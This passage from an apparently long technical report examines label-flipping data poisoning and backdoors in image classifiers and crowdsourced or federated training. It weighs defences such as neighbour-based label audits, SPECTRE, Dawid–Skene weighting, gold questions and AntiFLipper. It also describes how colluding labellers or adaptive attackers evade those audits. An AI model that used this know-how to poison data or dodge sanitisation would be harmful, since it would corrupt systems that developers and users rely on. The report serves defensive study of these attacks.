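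The article requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour, which clearly includes an intruder who edits a database. The phrase may not cover a paid annotator who deliberately gives false answers, because the annotator has permission to supply labels, but the sentence on data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties. The article also requires providers to state their system's accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics" in its instructions, but does not specify which metrics are relevant. If a provider gave only overall accuracy, a buyer could not tell whether the system had stopped recognising a rare class.

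These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

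## Tests of statistical label audits

A label audit scores each training example by how doubtful its label looks. The developer then deletes, corrects or rechecks the highest-scoring examples. Unlike a hash or an edit log, an audit can in principle find labels that were wrong from the start. In the most informative test so far, the scoring formula mattered less than the numerical features the researchers applied it to.

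### Measuring the harm of each example

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is Nelson and colleagues' name for the SpamBayes defence described earlier. It scores a message by how much training on it harms a small trial filter, averaged over five random selections of existing mail. The dictionary emails RONI caught were spam correctly labelled as spam, so that result doesn't show how well it finds flipped labels.

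Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which checks whether each training message makes a spam filter less accurate, would probably miss many flipped labels. The 1,500 flips of a FLIP attack together lower accuracy on ordinary pictures by only about three points, so the effect of a single flip is almost too small to measure. RONI also takes its test messages from the same collection as its training messages. If some of the test messages have flipped labels, a training message that improves the filter may seem to damage it.

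The method also scales poorly, as Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) point out in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Auditing 50,000 examples with five selections each takes at least 250,000 training runs, which is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for most neural networks.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

The method that Paudice and colleagues propose relies on similar examples usually having the same label.

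1. For each example, find the *k* most similar other examples, its nearest neighbours.
2. Find the most common label among them.
3. If that label's share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

An audit can also score each example by the share of its neighbours that have a different label. If 18 of an example's 20 neighbours have a different label, its score is 0.9.

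Suppose five fake invoices, all spam, lie close together on a line, and all other mail is far away. The table uses *k* = 3 and shows each message's score after an attacker relabels one or three of the invoices as legitimate.

| Message | Position | Nearest neighbours | Score if B is flipped | Score if A, B and C are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | B, C, D | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 21 | A, C, D | 3/3 | 1/3 |
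| C | 33 | A, B, D | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 46 | B, C, E | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| E | 60 | B, C, D | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the developer deletes every message with a score above one half, the audit works perfectly against the single flip. Against three flips, it keeps all three mislabelled messages and deletes D and E, the only correctly labelled ones. The relabelling rule with η = 0.6 would do worse, because it would change D and E to "legitimate" and complete the attack. A neighbour test follows the local majority, so it fails at about the same point as a flexible classifier.

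Paudice and colleagues tested their rule on breast tumour data, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam, with 100 training examples from each. Their simulated attacker tried every next flip, retrained a linear classifier each time, and kept the most damaging flip. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the tumours, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Relabelling brought the error almost back to normal in all three. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

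The attack was easy for the defence to counter because it tends to flip labels far from the decision boundary, where nearly all of an example's neighbours still have the correct label. Paudice and colleagues left for future work attackers who try to avoid detection or coordinate their flips. They also chose *k* using 100 trusted examples, as many as the training set contained, so a developer with that many could have trained on them instead. They set η to 0.5, which with two classes gives every example its neighbours' majority label, however narrow the majority.

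### Training loss and predicted probabilities

A developer who has already trained a model can score each label by its loss with almost no extra computation. The BadLabel experiments showed that this audit can miss a wrong label once the network has memorised it, because the label's loss is then low.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, reduce this problem by using only predictions from models that did not train on the example in question. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction. They then calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the models give to that class over all the examples with its label. If a picture labelled "deer" has a probability of being a truck that reaches the truck threshold, the method counts it as a probable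 mistake. (If several classes reach their thresholds, it picks the most probable one.)

For example, suppose the truck threshold is 0.8. A picture labeled "deer" is suspect if its truck probability is 0.85, but not if it is 0.6. Even if "truck" is the models' best guess in the second case, 0.6 is much lower than the probability they usually give trucks. The thresholds account for differences in the models' confidence between classes.

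Northcutt and colleagues assume that wrong labels are random within each true class. The repairs for one-directional flips rely on the same assumption. An attacker who chooses which examples to flip breaks it. If someone relabels most of the fake invoices from one supplier, the models used to check each invoice will have trained on others with the same wrong label, and may predict that label with high confidence.

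### Class averages and hidden groups

Another audit compares each example with the average of every class. If *f* is the example's list of features and μ_c is the average for class *c*, both scaled to length 1, then

score = (largest *f* · μ_c over all classes) − *f* · μ_(its own label)

The score is zero if the example is most similar to the average for its own label. Flipped examples distort these averages, but usually not by much. In the FLIP attack that relabels trucks as deer, about a fifth of the pictures labelled "deer" are mislabelled, so the average still mostly reflects real deer. A trimmed version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average, then recalculates the average.

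Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead look for a hidden group among examples that share a label. They train a network on the suspect data and record the features in one of its last layers. For each label, they find the direction in which these features vary most and score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then delete the highest-scoring examples and retrain the network.

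This method relies on the network having learned the backdoor. A trigger in the training pictures is a strong clue to the attacker's label, so the network learns features that respond to it, and those features set the poisoned pictures apart. The same search on raw pixels failed. Tran and colleagues prove that the separation is reliable if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of a class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. The method may work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

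Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found cases in which searching for the most variable direction fails. Their backdoor with a one-pixel trigger reached a 63% attack success rate with 125 poisoned pictures. With between 64 and 256 poisoned pictures, the search deleted clean pictures instead and made the attack more successful. Clean pictures of a class also differ from one another, and here they differed most in directions unrelated to the trigger. SPECTRE first estimates this ordinary variation with methods that a small share of bad examples can't distort much, then rescales the features so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. This makes the poisoned group stand out. In this test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely, whatever the number of poisoned pictures.

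Both methods delete 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, so the developer has to estimate that number first. The attackers in both papers also put triggers in the training pictures, but FLIP does not.

### The same test on different features

In October 2026 Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam published *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, mentioned earlier for repeating the FLIP attack. Its main experiment changes only the features and keeps the flipped labels and the audit the same. The attack is again FLIP with 1,500 flips in CIFAR-10 and the stripe trigger, but here it makes the network classify dogs as cats. The neighbour test uses *k* = 20 and measures similarity in features from three sources.

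- The poisoned network, which the researchers trained on the flipped labels.
- DINOv2, a public image encoder. It turns pictures into lists of numbers and learned to do so without labels, so the attack could not affect it.
- A network of the same design as the poisoned one, trained on the correct labels. No developer under attack would have this network, but it serves as a control.

The table gives two measures of how well the audits ranked the labels. AUROC is the chance that an audit scores a randomly chosen flipped label as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is higher when more of the labels ranked as most doubtful are flipped. Guessing gives 0.03 here, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

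| Source of the features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, average precision | Trimmed class averages, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Network trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The neighbour test is barely better than guessing when it uses the poisoned network's features. To reproduce the wrong labels, the network has learned features that place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. A mislabelled dog's neighbours then mostly have the same label, "cat", so its label looks correct. In the control, the same design trained on correct labels gives the best features of all, so the test doesn't fail simply because a small classifier's features are too crude.

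A larger version of DINOv2 raised average precision to 0.52 for the neighbour test and 0.87 for the trimmed averages. Scoring labels by the poisoned network's loss gave an AUROC of 0.757, so the loss carries some information about which labels are wrong, even though the network's features carry almost none.

Using another network's features does not help audits that ignore the labels within a class. Activation clustering, for example, splits the examples with the same label into two groups and treats one as suspect. For pictures labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. DINOv2 has not learned the backdoor, so the flipped pictures don't form their own group in its features.

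### What the audits delete and what remains

An audit is useful only if the model trained on the remaining data is better, so Dey and Islam retrained the network after each defence. They mainly compare against SPECTRE. According to their paper, Jha and colleagues tested three defences and recommended SPECTRE for defending against FLIP. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Class averages" means the trimmed version with DINOv2 features.

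| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

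A network trained on correct labels also mistakes 6.1% of dogs with stripes for cats, so even a perfect defence would not bring that error rate to zero. The corresponding rate for trucks is 0.1%.

SPECTRE stops the truck attack, but to catch at least 90% of the flipped trucks, it had to delete 8,555 pictures with correct labels. The class-average audit deleted 69, and an audit based on the poisoned network's loss deleted 14,382. On the dog attack, the class-average audit deleted 2,082 correct labels to catch 90% of the flips, and the loss audit deleted 29,393. SPECTRE didn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class.

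SPECTRE deletes many correctly labeled pictures, mostly because the auditor doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen. Its scores are comparable only within a class, so the researchers had it delete 20% of each class, or 10,000 pictures in total. Only 1,500 pictures had wrong labels, so at least 8,500 of the deleted ones were labeled correctly. When the researchers specified which class contained the flips, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of them in the dog attack and deleted only 1,739 correctly labeled pictures, which made it about as efficient as the class-average audit.

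The 90% comparison also uses a cut-off that a real developer couldn't find without knowing which labels are wrong. The numbers of deleted pictures in the table come from a simpler rule, which counts the pictures where more than half of the 20 neighbours have a different label. In the neighbour test, this rule caught 91.3% of the flips in the truck attack but only 67.7% in the dog attack. With 1,000 trusted pictures to set the cut-off, the test caught 81.9% of the dog flips and deleted about 1,000 more pictures.

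The DINOv2 audit is also faster. Processing all 50,000 pictures took 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE needs a fully trained network before it can score anything, so a developer has to train twice.

### Why a better ranking can leave a worse model

Researchers usually compare audits by AUROC, but on the dog attack, the audit with the higher AUROC was worse at stopping the attack. Confident Learning, also using DINOv2 features, had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.951 for the class-average audit. After each audit had deleted 2,728 pictures, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages.

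AUROC depends on how an audit ranks all the labels, but a developer deletes only the labels ranked most doubtful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are flipped and the developer deletes the 10 most doubtful. One audit ranks eight flipped labels at the very top and the other two halfway down the list. Its AUROC is 0.90, and the developer removes eight flipped labels. Another audit ranks 20 correct labels at the top, followed by all 10 flipped ones. Its AUROC is 0.98, but the developer removes no flipped labels.

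A high AUROC can also make a test look better than it is when flips are rare. The neighbour test's AUROC of 0.967 means that, on average, 3.3% of the correct labels look more doubtful than a flipped one. With 48,500 correct labels, that is about 1,600, which is more than the total number of flips.

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list, and by this measure class averages did score higher than Confident Learning, 0.73 to 0.35. But it doesn't reliably predict attack success either. On the truck attack, the neighbour test and Confident Learning had similar average precision (0.61 and 0.58), yet the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time after the neighbour test and 51.3% after Confident Learning. Dey and Islam also report that a refined neighbour test ranked labels better than the basic one by both measures, but attacks succeeded slightly more often after it. This is weaker evidence,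 because the differences were only about three points, little more than the variation between training runs.

The surviving flips matter because a backdoor doesn't need many. In the truck attack, the neighbour test left about 130 flips in the data, and the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time, close to the 12.4% that Jha and colleagues obtained with 150 flips. In the dog attack, the test left about 480 flips, and the attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time.

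### Where classes overlap

Dog and cat labels are harder to audit than truck and deer labels because some dogs look like cats. If most of a dog's neighbours are cats, the neighbour test gives the wrong label, "cat", a better score than the right one. As the earlier impossibility argument showed, the data alone may not be enough to tell whether such a picture has a flipped label or is just ambiguous.

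Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted, for each pair of classes, how many pictures of one class an attacker could relabel as the other without the new label differing from more than half of the neighbours' labels. The table compares this count with the results of the class-average audit.

| Attack | Pictures that could pass the neighbour test | Average precision | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after the audit |
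|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars as trucks | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats as dogs | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs as cats | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the backdoor where the count was zero and left about a quarter of attacks successful elsewhere. Counts of 72 and 265 pictures gave the same result, so the size of a nonzero count predicted little. The contrast between zero and nonzero counts depends on the truck attack alone, because the researchers trained networks for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90 possible, with a count of zero. The three other attacks use pairs with some of the highest counts, so the audit might do better on a typical pair. A developer who suspects an attack can't use the count as a warning, because calculating it requires the correct labels.

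### How far the results extend

All of these tests use CIFAR-10, one network design, one flip budget and the stripe trigger. The repeat of the corner-patch attack was too weak to test a defence. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to these pictures. A simple neighbour classifier using its features recognises 96.3% of them correctly, even though DINOv2 was not trained on CIFAR-10. Its training images were web pictures of similar things, so its features may not group medical scans or satellite images nearly as well. Network traffic or financial records would need a different encoder.

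The experiment also tested a backdoor, not the plain flips that make a model misclassify ordinary inputs. Scattered plain flips of easily recognised trucks should be easy to catch with DINOv2 features, because nearly all their neighbours would be labelled "truck". Flips that cover most of a small, distinctive group, as in the example with five invoices, should be much harder to catch. Each attack had only one source class. Jha and colleagues made another version of FLIP whose trigger works on pictures from all nine other classes, with 95.6% success at 1,500 flips, and the audits might rank differently against it.

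Dey and Islam tested only deletion. Correcting the doubtful labels or giving them less weight might keep more useful data, particularly where classes overlap.

### Attackers who plan for the audit

Most attacks in these tests were designed without considering an audit. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed how much such tests can overstate a defence's effectiveness. They tried five filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from class averages, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. The filters stopped every earlier attack they tested. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. By adding 3% more training examples, these attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a collection of spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

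The attackers placed their examples close together, so each one had near neighbours and looked normal to a filter that removes isolated points. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group, which lowers the loss on every example in it. Other constraints kept the group close enough to the class average to pass the filters. The results depended heavily on the data. One of the new attacks had hardly any effect when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, which are easy to separate.

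Koh and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than one who only flips labels. Their attacker can invent new examples and see the clean training data and the test set, while a label-flipping attacker has to find existing examples that are already close together. The same principle still applies to label flipping. Messages A, B and C in the earlier table escape the neighbour test because they are close together and their labels match.

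Dey and Islam tested the label-only case by giving the attacker the defender's features and scoring method and allowing only flips that would look ordinary. This reversed the ranking of the audits. The class-average audit had otherwise protected the model best, but it found only 1.4% of the flipped dogs when the attacker planned for it. The basic neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour test was also harder to evade, because at an equally strict limit the attacker could place only 5 flips that passed it, compared with 579 that passed the class-average audit.

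Using a different audit from the one the attacker expected did not measurably reduce the attack's success in tests where each audit deleted 5% of the data. Against flips planned for the class-average audit, the neighbour test caught 45.0% and the class-average audit caught 28.4%. The resulting attack success rates were 22.2% and 24.2%, respectively, which were too close to distinguish over three training runs.

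Avoiding the audit made the attack much less effective. By the paper's figures, these restricted attacks would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even if the developer had deleted nothing, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. An audit can therefore limit an attack even when it catches few of the flips. However, this attacker could choose only which labels to flip, not what to change them to, and did not redesign the rest of the attack around the audit. A more thorough attacker might do better, and trying again can be quick. Jha and colleagues estimate that producing a set of FLIP labels can take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

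## Checking labellers against one another

A label audit uses the examples and their labels, but not who supplied each label. Dishonest labellers usually supply many labels, so comparing labellers may reveal an attack even when each wrong label looks like an ordinary error.

### Honest errors

An attack is hard to see partly because honest label errors are common, even in benchmark data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular collections of images, text and sound. They used Confident Learning to pick out doubtful labels and showed each one to five paid workers, except in two very large collections, where the workers saw only a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

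On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The table lists six of the ten collections.

| Collection | Doubtful labels that the workers rejected | Wrong labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 90% | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 54% | 5.83% |
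| QuickDraw (sketches) | 75% | 10.12% |

These figures are lower limits, because nobody rechecked the labels that Confident Learning had passed. Not every "wrong" label has an obvious correction. The workers rejected 2,916 labels in ImageNet, but a majority preferred the program's suggestion in only 1,428 cases. In the others, they thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or could not agree.

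Northcutt and colleagues also found that most of the errors were systematic. Large networks reproduced them more often than small ones, so the errors evidently follow patterns that a model can learn.

### Wrong labels and hostile labels

Suppose a data set has 100,000 labels, of which 3,000 are honest errors, and an attacker flips another 100. A perfect error finder would flag 3,100 labels, and only about 3% of them would be the attacker's. If another finder also caught every wrong label but half of the labels it flagged were correct, roughly as in the study of ten collections, it would flag 6,200 labels, and 1.6% of them would be the attacker's.

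A developer who only wants clean data doesn't need to tell deliberate flips from honest mistakes, because correcting all 3,100 labels removes both. Having five people recheck each label takes 15,500 judgements, though. And if the developer doesn't identify the attacker, the attacker can flip more labels later, and the developer won't know whose other work to distrust.

Sorting the errors by labeller may help reveal an attack. If 100 people each label 1,000 examples and make honest errors 3% of the time, each will make about 30 errors, typically give or take 5. Someone who also flipped 100 labels would have about 130 wrong, far more than chance could explain. If the attacker spread the flips over 20 accounts, each would have about 35 wrong labels, which is within the normal range. A high count doesn't prove dishonesty, since the person may have received a difficult batch or misunderstood the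 instructions.

### Majority votes and estimated reliability

Few developers have a perfect way to find wrong labels, so they usually rely on repeated annotation, in which several people label the same example and the developer combines their answers. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With five people, it is wrong 0.9% of the time, but each example costs five times as much to label as it would with one person.

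Voting also limits how many labels a dishonest group can flip. Suppose 5% of the labellers work together and each example goes to three people at random. The group will have a majority on 0.7% of the examples, so it can flip that share of the labels instead of the 5% it could flip without voting. Some targeted attacks need no more than that, but they depend on flipping particular examples, and random assignment stops the group from choosing them.

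A majority vote gives a careless labeller's answer the same weight as a careful labeller's. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates how reliable each labeller is and weights their answers by that estimate. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *Attack under Disguise* how it works with two classes, such as "truck" and "car". The two unknowns for each labeller are the chance of answering "truck" for a truck and the chance of answering "car" for a car. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps until the results stop changing.

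1. Compare each person's answers with the current best estimate of the truth, and update that person's reliability.
2. Use everyone's reliability to recalculate the probability of each label for each example.

Suppose trucks and cars are equally common, and Anna is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Anna calls a vehicle a truck, and the other two call it a car. The chance of these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if it is a truck and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is a car. The probability that it is a truck is therefore 0.152/0.170, or 89%, although the majority said "car".

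The method can estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers because reliable people agree with others more often. In a simplified version, each person is equally reliable on both classes, at rates *a*, *b* and *c*. If Anna and Ben make mistakes independently, they agree at the rate *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which rearranges to

2 × (agreement of Anna and Ben) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

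Here Anna agrees with each of the others 59% of the time, while Ben and Carl agree with each other 52%. Combining the three equations gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81. If Anna does better than guessing, *a* must be 0.95, which matches her true accuracy.

### Labellers who agree on purpose

This calculation fails if the mistakes are not independent. Suppose Ben and Carl copy their answers from a shared list that is right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on everything, and each still agrees with Anna 59% of the time.

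| Labeller | True reliability | Estimate if all work independently | Estimate if Ben and Carl share answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 95% | 59% |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Carl | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The method rates the two copiers, Ben and Carl, as perfect and Anna, the best labeller, as careless. A better formula would not help, because the three would have produced the same set of answers if Ben and Carl really were perfect and Anna careless.

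With more labellers, copying on this scale is easy to notice. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups labellers by the similarity of their answers, much as researchers grouped webmail accounts by their votes. The method then uses questions with known answers to identify the fraudulent groups, because honest, accurate labellers also agree with one another.

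Labellers who lie only occasionally are much harder to notice. Suppose all three labellers are normally 95% reliable, but Ben and Carl agree to give the same false answer on 20 of 1,000 examples. The rate at which Ben and Carl agree rises only from 90.5% to 90.7%. Because Anna contradicts them on nearly all of the 20, the formula estimates her reliability at 93% and theirs at 95%. When Anna disagrees with one of their false labels, the formula gives that label a 97% chance of being right.

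Miao and colleagues simulated such behaviour on three sets of real answers from paid workers, who had judged whether smiles were genuine, whether two product descriptions matched, and whether tweets were positive. Simulated labellers who always contradicted the others got low reliability ratings and had little effect, while those who agreed on most examples got high ratings and did far more damage. In the smile data, two of these more agreeable labellers among 64 honest workers changed over 10% of the combined labels. In the tweet data, the change was at most about 2%, even when more than a quarter of the labellers were dishonest.

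The tweets had 20 honest labels each and the smiles about eight, which probably explains part of the difference. Honest people may also disagree more about smiles, so fewer false votes would be enough to change the result. The simulated attacker knew all the honest answers, which favours the attack. Miao and colleagues also counted every changed label as a success, including any that changed from wrong to right.

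Chen, Yang and colleagues found in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) that similar behaviour misled several other methods of combining votes, even when the attacker did not know which one was in use. They add that labellers on real platforms can often choose their own examples. This removes the protection of random assignment, because a small group can concentrate on examples where honest labellers disagree.

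### Test questions

A developer can also mix in questions whose answers are already known, often called gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who labels 1,000 examples would get about 32 gold questions.

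These test questions easily expose a person who answers at random, since that person would get about half of them wrong if there were two choices. They are much less likely to expose someone who lies selectively. In the traffic-sound experiment, the attacker relabelled about a quarter of the trucks, or 0.7% of all vehicles in the training data. A labeller who lied at that rate would have an 80% chance of not lying on any of the 32 test questions. Extra questions about trucks would help, but as with a trusted set, the developer would have to guess the target to know to add them.

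Labellers may also learn to recognise the test questions. The supply of checked answers is limited, so the same questions come up repeatedly, and labellers can warn one another about them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that pools information from many labellers to predict which questions are tests. The system still worked when the platform randomised the questions or generated new ones automatically.

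In an experiment, workers who could see which questions were suspected tests spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. They were not trying to mislabel anything, so the experiment doesn't show how an attacker would behave. But a labeller who can recognise the tests can answer them correctly and give false labels elsewhere, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of honesty.

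Test questions are harder to write for preference labels, because in many pairs neither answer is clearly better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using pairs for which the better answer is highly certain. A labeller could pass such a test by labelling the obvious pairs honestly and lying only about the close ones.

### When the server never sees the labels

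In federated learning, a server trains a shared model without collecting the training data. It sends the current model to clients, which may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which records how the weights changed. The server averages the updates, usually counting those from clients with more data more heavily, and begins another round.

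This arrangement helps protect privacy, but the server can't recheck a label or send the same example to three people. It has to judge clients by their updates, and honest clients may send very different ones. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, give the example of a handwriting collection divided by writer, where people contribute different amounts of data in different styles. A client with only cat pictures will also send an unusual update, even if all its labels are correct.

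*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to allow for such differences. Each client tests the current model on its own data and reports, for every class, how many examples it has and how many the model got right. The server combines the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates what each client should have reported.

Suppose the model recognises 90% of trucks and 50% of cats. A client with 20 trucks and 80 cats should report an accuracy of 58%, so that figure is not suspicious. A client with 50 of each should report 70%, but if it has swapped the two labels, the model's correct answers will count as mistakes and the reported accuracy will be much lower. The server also checks whether the client's changes to the last layer of the network point in an unusual direction. It gives suspicious clients less weight and excludes those it flags repeatedly.

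The main tests divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients. Attackers swapped labels between pairs of classes, and flipped all the labels they held except where noted in the table. "Attackers found" covers three runs of each test.

| Attackers' share of clients | Honest clients' data | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, AntiFLipper | Attackers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Moderately different | 74.3% | 74.1% | All |
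| 30% | Moderately different | 61.0% | 72.4% | All |
| 40% | Moderately different | 44.2% | 72.0% | All |
| 40%, flipping a quarter of their labels | Moderately different | 73.6% | 72.1% | All |
| 40% | Very different | 43.8% | 49.1% | 23 of 24 |
| 40%, sending false reports | Very different | 43.8% | 43.1% | 1 of 24 |

AntiFLipper worked very well against a large attack on moderately different clients. It also found every attacker on MNIST, where accuracy with 40% attackers was 98.7%, against about 50% for plain averaging. But finding attackers does not always improve the model. Accuracy did not improve with 10% attackers, and when attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, excluding them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points because the server also lost their correct labels.

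The result in the last row has the same cause as Ben and Carl's perfect scores. When clients' data differ greatly, a few clients may hold most of the examples of a class. If most of those clients are attackers, the server's estimate of normal accuracy on that class comes largely from their reports. Still, ignoring the differences between clients would be worse. A simpler version that used clients' overall accuracy excluded 18 of the 20 clients on average when all of them were honest.

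In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) have the server learn what honest updates look like from the first 5 to 15 rounds, which they assume are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the server sorts the updates into two groups by direction and treats the larger, denser group as honest. It records how similar the updates in that group are, and later rejects any update whose similarity score is far outside the normal range.

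The GShield test used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another. The table shows the share of the attacked class that the final model recognised after five rounds without attackers, for GShield and for the best of four other defences.

| Data | 5% attackers, best other defence | 5% attackers, GShield | 25% attackers, best other defence | 25% attackers, GShield |
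|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 36.2% | 79.5% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 86.3% | 91.1% | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST (digits) | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield did best in every column, but its advantage was small on the images with 5% attackers. The paper's headline claim, an improvement of 43% to 65% on the attacked class, matches only one setting, the first row with 5% attackers. On the same data, one of the other defences recognised 80% of the attacked class with 10% attackers, more than twice the best result with 5%. More attackers should not do less harm, so the outcome may depend heavily on which clients were malicious. The assumption of clean early rounds also matters, because attackers present from the start would help define what counts as normal.

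### How many clients an attacker could control

Attacker shares of 25% or 40% may be unrealistic for a large service. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), by researchers from the University of Massachusetts and Google, notes that an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. It argues that an attacker who poisons clients' data could control at most 0.1% of clients.

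At that share, their strongest label-flipping attacks did little harm even with plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwriting, from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Another passage in the paper gives the loss on handwriting as about 5 points. The server picks only a few clients for each round, so most rounds include no attacker. If it picks 50 and 0.1% of all clients are hostile, 95% of rounds will include no hostile clients.

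The attackers in these tests also had far more data than honest clients. Each attacker had 20,000 to 50,000 flipped examples, while honest clients in the two image collections had only 20 to 50 examples on average. Capping the amount of data per client reduced the damage further. On the two image collections, attackers who made up 1% of clients did negligible harm even if each had 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client.

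Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service can keep out fake accounts, which webmail providers have struggled to do. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that taking over a real client costs $100, while adding a fake one costs $1. In a test with 3,400 honest clients and a limit on the size of updates, adding 850 fake clients for $850 lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. That test was not specific to label flipping, which might do less damage. At $1 each, adding fakes equal to 0.1% of a service's billion clients would cost about $1 million.

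The share of clients that are malicious can also be a misleading measure. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started with a model that already recognised 97.5% of test sketches from ten QuickDraw classes. Ten clients then trained its last layer further, and the malicious ones relabelled all their circles as doughnuts.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circle labels flipped | Circles classified as doughnuts |
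|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients had no effect, while three did some damage because they happened to hold most of the circles. This fits the theory that an attacker must outweigh the correct labels in the affected group. The model was also harder to corrupt than the traffic-sound network, perhaps because it had already learned circles from correct labels and the attack could alter only its last layer. Each figure comes from a single run.

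Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results don't rule out harm to a small group whose examples come mostly from hostile clients.

A trusted set lets the server compare a client's updates with something besides other clients' updates. In a defence called FLTrust, the server trains a copy of the model on its own checked examples and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. With 1,000 checked sketches, FLTrust reduced the success rate of the three-client attack from 12.6% to 0.8%, but it could not help when all ten clients were malicious. It also worked less well when honest clients' data differed. In Rahman and colleagues' test with 40% attackers and moderately different data, FLTrust with 100 checked pictures reached 69.2% accuracy but gave no weight to 44% of the honest clients.

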